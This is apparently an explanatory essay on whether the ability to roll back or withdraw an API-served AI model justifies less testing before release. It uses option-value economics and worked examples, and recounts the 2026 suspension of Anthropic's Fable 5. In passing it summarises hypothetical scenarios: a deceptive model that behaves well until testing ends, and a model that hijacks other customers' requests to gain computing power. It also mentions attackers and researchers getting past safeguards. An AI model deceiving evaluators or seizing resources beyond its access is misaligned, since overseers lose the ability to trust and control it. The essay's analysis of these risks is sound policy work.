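# Does the ability to roll back an API-served AI model justify less precaution before release?

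## What does rolling back an AI model mean, and what precaution is at stake?

Companies release large AI models to the public in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers that they or a cloud partner control, and let people send it requests. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download. Only a company that keeps the model can change, restrict or withdraw it after release. Microsoft restricted Bing Chat in 2023, for example, and OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025. This raises the question, for developers and regulators, of whether a developer that can undo a release may do less testing and build fewer safeguards beforehand.

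### How an API-served model reaches its users

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In an API-served model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, an arrangement some writers call closed deployment. Users send requests through a chat website or through another company's software, which connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers.

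A developer can alter each of several layers between the user and a model's weights without retraining the model. For example, customers need an account to use Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic can limit or close that account. Anthropic also writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's own words. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from such a prompt that gives the dates on which Anthropic suspended and restored Fable 5. The passage allowed Claude to tell people about these events, which were too recent for its training data.

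Another layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI models that check requests or answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request that trips a cybersecurity classifier goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Fable 5 also shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, so one model supports two products with quite different risks. Some customers buy Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which puts a second company between them and Anthropic.

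A deployment correction is any change that a developer makes after release to reduce harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted these changes into five classes:

- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account
- limits on how often people can use the model
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text the model can take in at once
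- bans on certain uses, for example in high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which runs from removing the model from the market to destroying it

Rollback means replacing a released model or update with an earlier version, so that users keep a working service. Withdrawal means ending all access to a released model, temporarily or permanently. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 in response to a US government order and began restoring it on 1 July. The choice between rollback and withdrawal depends partly on what the developer knows about the fault, because rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't share it. O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases in which the developer is unsure whether it does and withdraws earlier versions as well.

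### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such a release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

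Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can partly withdraw an open-weight model by taking it down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once.

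According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, detect and investigate suspicious behaviour, cut off a user, strengthen the safeguards or retire the model. Once someone downloads the model, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can train it further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer finding out.

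A model can also move from one category to the other. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 as soon as it announced the model in July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. During those eleven days, Moonshot could have withdrawn Kimi K3 much as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Afterwards, it could only close its own service. Few people could run the model at home, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run such models), but anyone with that equipment could now run it without Moonshot's permission.

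### What precaution consists of and what it costs

Pre-deployment precaution means the testing, safeguards, delay or refusal to release that a developer applies before users get access. Most leading developers have published policies covering some of these measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models. Nine set out conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The most common concerns include help with making biological weapons and with cyberattacks.

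Developers use capability tests to find out whether a model has reached such a threshold. Testing the finished product can mislead, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still answer it when given a cleverer prompt. OpenAI's policy is therefore to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. This testing requires specialists, computing time and often a second version of the model.

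Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses before real attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's defences in the weeks before its launch. They found no universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. They could not rule one out, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

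Safeguards cost money to build and can burden customers after release. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber protections. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to catch more harmful ones. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That is a small fraction of a very large number of sessions, and some of the people affected were debugging ordinary software. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained the company's filters blocked too much, and that the company had admitted at launch that some benign requests would probably be blocked at first. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, a rule that it said "carries real costs" with customers.

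A simpler drawback of delay is that people go without the model while they wait. ITPro reports that Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, in April 2026. The general public got a model of that class, with safeguards, in June. Researchers and small firms outside the partner group missed whatever good Fable 5 could have done them in those two months. Such losses are hard to measure because nobody observes them.

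Refusing to release a model gives up all its benefits, at least until something changes. OpenAI's policy rules out deploying a model with what it calls High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. xAI, which makes the Grok models, accepts a model for deployment only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Dries Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that the bar should be higher still when a government blocks a release, which he thinks makes sense only where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

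The precautionary principle is the usual justification for all this spending on protection against harms that may never occur. In its weak form, which the 1992 Rio Declaration states for the environment, a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective preventive measures even without full scientific certainty. In its strong form, whoever proposes a risky activity must show that it is safe before going ahead, even if the evidence of danger is speculative and the precaution is expensive.

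Both appear in law and scholarship. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study that applies the precautionary principle to AI, cites a European Union court ruling that gives public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. It also draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle concerns worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. The Rio Declaration's wording covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, so even if a developer could reverse every effect of a bad release, serious damage would still be a ground for precaution.

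### Three things that "reversible" can describe

People who call an API release reversible may mean that the decision to release, the state of the model or the effects on the world can be reversed. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), the economist Aviel Verbruggen distinguishes the revocability of an action from the reversibility of a system. He measures revocability by what it costs to revoke the action as time passes, and defines reversibility as the system's ability to maintain and restore the way it functions.

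The decision to release a model is revocable if the developer can stop offering it, as it can when the model is served through an API. But withdrawal tends to do more harm the longer the model has been available. On the first day it disappoints some curious users, while a year later it may break products that other companies have built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries such a failure could cause deaths or large economic losses.

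The state of a model is reversible if the developer can restore its earlier behaviour, usually by loading saved weights or putting back an old system prompt or classifier. This is largely an engineering matter. Reversing the decision to release the model is a separate matter, and a developer may be able to do one without the other. Moonshot can restore an old version of Kimi K3 on its own servers, but the copies that other people downloaded will stay as they are. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model without knowing how to repair it.

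The effects on the world are reversible only to the extent that someone can repair what the model did, or what people did with it, while it was available. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, attackers get past the filters of an imaginary company's model, which gives out, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The company then removes all access to the model, which prevents further answers, but anyone who already received the process still has it.

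Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the impacts last, how much it costs to undo them, and whether something else can replace what people lost. Substitutes reduce what customers lose when a model is withdrawn. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to a weaker one. No comparable substitute exists for a secret that has been stolen or a person who has died.

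### The argument from rollback to lighter precaution

The idea that control after release should affect how much precaution is needed before it is common in the literature on open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the steps a developer takes before an open-weight release matter more because the release is irreversible. The same reasoning suggests that those steps matter somewhat less when the developer can still act after release. Tse and colleagues explicitly conclude that proprietary models can tolerate higher risk thresholds, provided internal governance is effective, because built-in safeguards and restricted access absorb some of the risk before it escalates. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* observes that API access appeals to US policymakers because providers can monitor use, moderate misuse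 and rescind access.

Existing rules may allow less precaution for models that can be rolled back. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, safeguards should take account of how the developer releases and distributes the model. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared already makes speed of repair part of the case for release. For models that need its stricter deployment standard, the company must show that it will promptly find and fix any breach of the safeguards.

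O'Brien and colleagues have something more modest in view. They offer deployment corrections as a contingency plan for cases where precaution before release falls short, and a contingency plan does not reduce what comes before it. The argument for lighter precaution treats the power to correct as a partial replacement for testing and safeguards. For that it needs five premises:

1. Faults will be noticed. Someone able to act learns of a harmful behaviour or use soon after it starts, so that the detection lag, the time between the start of the harm and its discovery, is short.
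2. The developer can act quickly and completely. A correction or withdrawal takes effect before much more harm occurs, and it reaches every route to the model, including resale through cloud platforms.
3. Little harm remains. Once the developer has corrected or withdrawn the model, the residual harm, which continues or which nobody can repair, is small.
4. No copies survive. Nobody has stolen the weights, and nobody has recreated the model's dangerous abilities by distillation, the training of another model on its outputs.
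5. The developer will act. It uses its power when it should, even if that means losing revenue, angering customers or falling behind a competitor.

If all five hold, a mistaken release does limited damage for a limited time, so precaution beforehand prevents less harm. The five are meant to support the claim that a developer serving a model through an API may justifiably do less testing, build fewer safeguards or wait less time before release than if it could never take the model back.

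## Why would the power to withdraw a model justify less caution before release?

People take more care over decisions they cannot undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of marriage. Couples have reason to do far more beforehand to keep their options open where divorce is difficult than where it is easy. The argument for lighter precaution applies the same reasoning to AI models. A developer that can withdraw a model next month has less reason to spend this month looking for every fault, and the public goes without the model during that search.

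### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed the theory behind this argument in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. Logging would destroy the forest for good, and nobody knew how much either use would be worth in future. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should mark down the expected benefits of logging, because logging gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

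Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning as a model with two periods. In the first, the owner of a piece of land either develops it or preserves it. At the start of the second, the owner learns what each use will be worth from then on. An owner who preserved the land can now pick the better use, while one who developed it has no choice left. Fisher compares this with a common shortcut, which he admits to having used himself: put average values in place of the unknown future benefits and settle both periods at once. The shortcut undervalues preservation by an amount that he calls the option value:

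option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possibilities. The first term is the owner's expected benefit from choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the expected benefit from choosing now. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the truth can still make the choice that looked best beforehand. According to the OECD, the concept applies only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more.

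Publishing a model's weights is permanent, and its consequences are uncertain, though people will know more about them in a year. A developer that serves the model through an API instead can still withdraw it when they do. That is a good reason to require less precaution before an API release than before an open-weight release.

The power to withdraw a model is not by itself a reason to release it this month instead of next month. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, and Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns by waiting. Their result supports early release only if waiting has significant disadvantages, or if the developer must let people use the model to learn what it needs to know, and advocates of early release claim both.

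### Why delay can also be irreversible

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is a version of the precautionary principle based on option value. It holds that when regulators face a possible irreversible loss of unknown size and likelihood, they should pay something extra now to remain able to prevent it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in.

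His earlier essay compares this premium to the price of a financial option, and one of his examples is the right to abandon a project at a fixed price if a specified bad event occurs. API access gives a developer much the same right over a release. The premium is the developer's expense of running the model on its own computers and the revenue it loses from customers who want their own copy.

The principle does not always favour waiting. Sunstein notes that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. He also warns that measures against one irreversible risk can increase another, as when a country replaces fossil fuels with nuclear power. Regulators then have to compare the size and likelihood of irreversible losses on every side.

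Delaying a useful model can also cause harm that a later release cannot repair. Suppose a hospital could have used the model in March to find a security flaw in its software, but the model is not released until June. If criminals find the flaw in April, the June release cannot undo the damage. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible for AI, since both require regulators to consider what is lost when a technology is wrongly blocked.

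But Sunstein's remark about time also weakens the case for early release. He writes that even where divorce is easy, a couple who marry and then part will still have been married for that period. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a model after three weeks, people will still have had three weeks to use it, and the withdrawal does not undo what they did with it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 30% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe model does 10 units of good and an unsafe one does 40 units of harm. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them for a real model. On average, one period of release is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. A permanent release covers both periods and is worth −10, so the developer should not release the model.

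Now suppose the developer always discovers an unsafe model at the end of the first period and withdraws it completely. The first period is still worth −5. In the second, the model stays in use only if it is safe, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7. The total is +2, so the power to withdraw the model makes release worthwhile.

| Choice | If the model is safe (70%) | If it is unsafe (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
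| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release permanently | 20 | −80 | −10 |
| Release, and withdraw if unsafe | 20 | −40 | +2 |

The 7 is the option value in Fisher's formula. A developer that learned nothing in the first period would do best to offer no model in the second, which is worth 0, while a developer that learned the truth can expect 7. To learn it, the developer accepts an expected loss of 5 in the first period.

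This example is a special case of a model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a planner who decides how widely society should adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per period, and with probability µ it also does damage d. The planner multiplies whatever happens in the second period by a discount factor δ. If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully at the start is worth

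b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the payoff leads to a plus.)

In the example, b is 10, δ is 1 and d is 50, because an unsafe model causes a net loss of 40 after its benefit of 10 is counted. Releasing a model that can be withdrawn is then worthwhile as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below one in three. For a permanent release, the limit is b/d, or one in five. If the chance is between those two limits, release is worthwhile only if the model can be withdrawn.

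Gans's planner is even more careful if adoption is permanent but can start small. With the same numbers, the planner would adopt fully at once only if the chance of harm were at most one in nine. Above that, starting small is better because it may reveal the harm before the planner has committed everyone.

These limits show when to release a model, but the argument for lighter precaution is about how much to spend beforehand. For example, a developer might have a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe and a test that takes no time and never errs. An untested permanent release is worth 10 and a tested one is worth 18, so the developer should pay up to 8 for the test. If the developer can withdraw the model after one period, an untested release is worth 14, so the test is worth only 4. Over ten periods, the test is worth 40 before a permanent release but still only 4 before a reversible one.

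The argument is strongest in this case. A test that costs 6 would be worth buying before an open-weight release but not before an API release, because the developer will soon find the fault anyway and the harm in the meantime is small. The saving shrinks for riskier models. At the original 30%, the test is worth 14 before a permanent release and 12 before a reversible one.

### What happens when rollback works less well

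The total of +2 assumes that withdrawal ends all the harm. Suppose instead that an unsafe first period leaves 10 units of harm in the second, despite the withdrawal. This happens with probability 0.3, so it lowers the expected total by 3, to −1. The developer breaks even if the residual harm is about 6.7, one-sixth of the harm the unsafe model would have done had it stayed available.

Imperfect detection has a similar effect. Let q be the chance that the developer discovers an unsafe model by the end of the first period, and suppose it otherwise keeps the model running. The expected value is then 2 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 40, or 12q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 5/6. A developer that would miss one unsafe model in five should therefore not release this model. If q is below 5/12, finding no problems is such weak evidence of safety that the developer should withdraw the model after the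 first period anyway.

Minor weaknesses also add up. A residual harm of 5 leaves the total at +0.5, and a 90% chance of detection leaves it at +0.8, so release would still be worthwhile with either one alone, but the two together bring the total to −0.7.

Adding a 0.1% chance that release causes a disaster with a loss of 10,000 in the first period lowers the total by 10, from +2 to −8. Rollback can't prevent this loss, because it comes before the developer has learned anything. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth 10 before either an API release or an open-weight release, so keeping control of the model doesn't reduce the precaution's value.

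Rollback is still valuable in this last case. The information from the first period is still worth 7, but obtaining it now means a loss of 15 instead of 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a similar confusion by the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had mistaken the option value of preserving land for the net benefit of preserving it. The net benefit can be negative even though the option value never is. Similarly, a developer may be wrong to release a model even if it is right that the power to withdraw the model is valuable.

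Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to the harms people feared from computers and the internet. His conclusion is much more convincing for these harms than for a disaster that is over before anyone can react.

### Does a developer have to release a model to understand it?

In Gans's model, the planner can discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption of AI, even more so if society can reverse the decision. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of his work, the harm from misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers are all hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

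OpenAI has long defended its releases on similar grounds. It follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of increasingly capable models, watching how people use each one and applying the lessons to the next. In April 2023, it said that no amount of research and testing would let it predict every way people would use or abuse its technology. It also said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, so it was not presenting real-world use as a substitute for that work.

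O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release misses problems. Testing methods are still new, and a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to check them all. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems, or when attackers try something the testers didn't think of. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

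People also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, by connecting it to other tools or writing better prompts. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Home-made software agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. No test under the old limit would have revealed this. Tech Policy Press (2024) likewise observes that users have drawn new abilities out of released models, so evaluations before release may greatly underestimate what a model can do.

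Laboratory tests will always miss something, so they can never fully replace real use. That does not mean a developer with a working rollback gains little by delaying release for more tests, because an imperfect test may still be better than learning from use.

In the two-period example, suppose the developer spends the whole first period testing and releases the model in the second only if it passes. If the tests catch an unsafe model with probability λ, this plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − λ) × 40, or 12λ − 5. It matches the +2 from immediate release with perfect rollback when λ is 7/12, or about 58%, so the tests can miss two in five unsafe models and the plan still does as well. This calculation leaves out the cost of the tests but includes what the public loses by waiting.

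Fisher and Hanemann faced much the same dispute over land. Freeman had pointed out that the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the missing information. They agreed, but said the practical importance of this point depended on whether development really was the only way to get the information, and on how much development it would take. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study a wild plant's value as medicine without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought most decisions in their field were like the plant case, because the main uncertainty was about environmental damage rather than profit.

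Questions about AI models divide in a similar way. To find out whether students will learn less with a chatbot, a developer almost has to let students use one. But specialists can test in private whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They may fail to get help that a cleverer attacker would get, but finding that out from the attacker would be far worse. The harms that developers can discover only through use tend to be widespread and gradual, which gives developers time to respond. The case for learning from use is weakest for the most severe harms, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself.

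Even when only use can reveal a model's fault, a small amount of use may be enough. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right amount depends on how quickly further development stops adding information. Gans (2024) has himself called for more small-scale experiments with AI, to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. If releasing the model to a small group would expose the fault, the need to learn from use does not justify releasing it to everyone.

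Some information comes only with time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if society gradually learns about the risks of a new technology, it should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Gans attributes his disagreement largely to their assumption that this knowledge comes with time regardless of how many people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both by expanding its technology and by waiting. In their model, a side effect may stay hidden until enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

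Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company bears less of the harm than society does, or gains more from success. In the two-period example, the 40 units of harm fall on everyone. A developer that bore only half of them would expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 per period, so it would release the model permanently despite an expected loss of 10 to society. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly what it wants.

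Their model treats expansion as irreversible, so a developer with a reliable rollback could reasonably ask for a looser limit. Some limit would still be needed, because being able to roll back a release doesn't make its harms appear sooner. If a harm takes a year to appear, the developer has no reason to roll back until then.

### Replacing precaution or adding to it

Several writers value control after release without concluding that developers may do less before it. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued for what he called structured access, which allows safe uses of a model while making it harder to misuse or modify. Serving a model through an API is one form of structured access. Shevlane was comparing controlled access with open distribution, and his reasons for preferring controlled access do not establish how much testing a developer who chooses it may skip.

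Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that holding companies liable for harm after the fact works better than restricting them in advance in many of the situations he models, although the right approach depends heavily on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. Liability and rollback are both used after something has gone wrong, and they work best when the damage is small enough for someone to repair or pay for.

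O'Brien and colleagues treat corrections after release as a contingency plan. They also defend the attention developers give to testing before release, arguing that good safety engineering puts removing hazards from a design ahead of responding to accidents. Tech Policy Press calls preparation for incidents after release part of "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection that may each stop what the others miss.

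Suppose a quick test catches 80% of unsafe models before release, and the developer applies it to the earlier model with a 30% chance of being unsafe. With both the test and a perfect rollback, release is worth 11.6. With the rollback alone, it is worth 2. With the test alone, where any model that passes is released permanently, it is worth 9.2. For a model this risky, a developer that could have only one should keep the test.

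## Can a developer withdraw a model quickly and completely?

The two-period example assumed that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model for every user at once. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can come close to this, but it can also choose a less drastic option. The options differ in how fast they work and how much they disrupt customers who have done nothing wrong.

### From banning one user to switching off the model

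The narrowest correction is to block particular users. The developer adds an account or internet address to a blocklist, and its servers refuse requests from that source. The model doesn't change, so a ban can take effect within minutes. In spring 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the developer did so quickly.

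Banning someone who misuses a model disrupts other users little if the developer can identify that person. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach the model through another company's app. If one of those people misuses the model, the developer may have to choose between cutting off the whole app and letting that person keep using the model.

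An allowlist instead cuts off everyone except the users named on it. It suits cases where the developer can't tell which users are dangerous but knows some customers it trusts, such as emergency services. However, attackers could break into those customers' accounts, which is why the imaginary company in the airborne rabies scenario decides against keeping trusted customers connected.

A developer can limit frequency of use through a counter on its servers, capping the prompts a user sends per hour, the calls the model makes to outside software, or the number of applications that customers build on it. This usually means changing a setting, so it is fast too. A cap slows misuse that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, but does little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer. Among legitimate customers, it mostly hurts the heaviest users. For example, a software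 agent that sends hundreds of requests to finish one job may stop halfway through.

Restrictions on capabilities vary much more in speed. A developer can quickly shorten the context window, the amount of text the model takes in at once, or switch off its access to the web. Any prompt longer than the new window then fails, so a customer's tool for reading long contracts might suddenly stop working. A new classifier takes longer because the developer has to train it and check that it doesn't block too much. Retraining the model is slower still and may not remove the problem. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

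Classifiers can also deprive legitimate users of much of a model's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This drop overstates the loss in ordinary use, where a weaker model answers many of the blocked requests. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Anthropic can narrow a classifier once it knows more, and it has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

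A developer can ban a use, such as running medical equipment, by rewriting its terms of service. This is quick, but a customer who ignores the new terms can continue until the developer finds out. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that such bans require "know your customer" procedures, meaning checks on who the customers are and what they do with the model. A ban also takes the product away from businesses in the banned field that use it carefully.

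Shutdown is the broadest correction. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the computers that run it, destroy the model, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return. To take it off the market, the developer only has to stop its servers from accepting requests for it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

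Staff still have to decide to shut a model down. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that begins hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. An automatic rule suspends most access once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five, the security team has concluded that there was a hack, but it doesn't know the cause. It consults the company's response plan and shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. It learns only afterwards that the model was responsible. Even that response would be too slow for some failures. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic shutdown would be faster, but a rule sensitive enough to catch every real emergency would also switch the model off for false alarms.

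### Why an older version has to be ready

Customers lose less from a shutdown if they can switch to an alternative, such as the previous version. To restore that version, a developer needs its weights, the system prompt and classifiers that went with them, and enough computers to serve everyone who was using the new one. If it has given those computers other work, it has to free them first. Even a developer with large resources may need time to do this. OpenAI took about a day to roll back an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

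Keeping old versions running is expensive, so companies retire them, which removes versions that customers could have gone back to. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop six models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It suggested a replacement for each and kept one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans. Customers had a month to adapt, which an emergency withdrawal would not allow.

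When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Opus 4.8 was already running and available as a fallback, but customers' software did not necessarily switch to it. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests for Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing the morning after the withdrawal.

An automatic switch would have kept such software running, but some customers would not want one. A hospital that tested its record-keeping tool with one model may prefer an error message to answers from a model it has never tested. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers in safety-critical fields write a fallback into their contract, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest exceptions to any guaranteed minimum uptime, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model just to meet its contract.

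### What cloud resale adds

Developers that sell a model through cloud platforms need other companies to cooperate in withdrawing it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day. These resellers had little reason to resist, since the withdrawal followed a government order. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require any partner that holds a model's weights to carry out the developer's corrections.

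Repairs can take much longer to reach cloud customers. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes how hard it is to run the service on three different hardware platforms. According to a timeline from FAUN.dev, Anthropic fixed a bug in how it routed requests on 4 September, but the fix was not complete on Google's cloud until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

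Some Amazon customers may therefore have waited two weeks for a fix that Anthropic already had. These bugs only made answers worse, but if they had been dangerous, Anthropic would have had to choose between leaving the model available on those platforms and cutting it off there until the fix arrived.

### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

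That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern Time that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21pm it received an export-control directive, a legal order restricting who may receive a technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either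 model without government approval.

IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, stamped 12:50am on 13 June, which was 8:50pm on 12 June in Washington if the stamp is in Coordinated Universal Time. Axios reports that users had lost access by about 10pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

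A developer that controls its model can therefore end access in an evening, even with several cloud companies involved. Deciding to do so took longer, and Fable 5 stayed available throughout Friday's argument. By the time it went offline, the public had had access for three days. If someone had been using it for a serious attack, those three days would have mattered more than the five hours.

The withdrawal also affected far more people than the order covered. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But it covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled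 both models for everyone, including American customers.

If Anthropic had collected users' nationalities before launch, it might have kept some customers connected, although signing up would have been slower and more intrusive for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer that plans to rely on precise corrections has to do some of the preparation before release.

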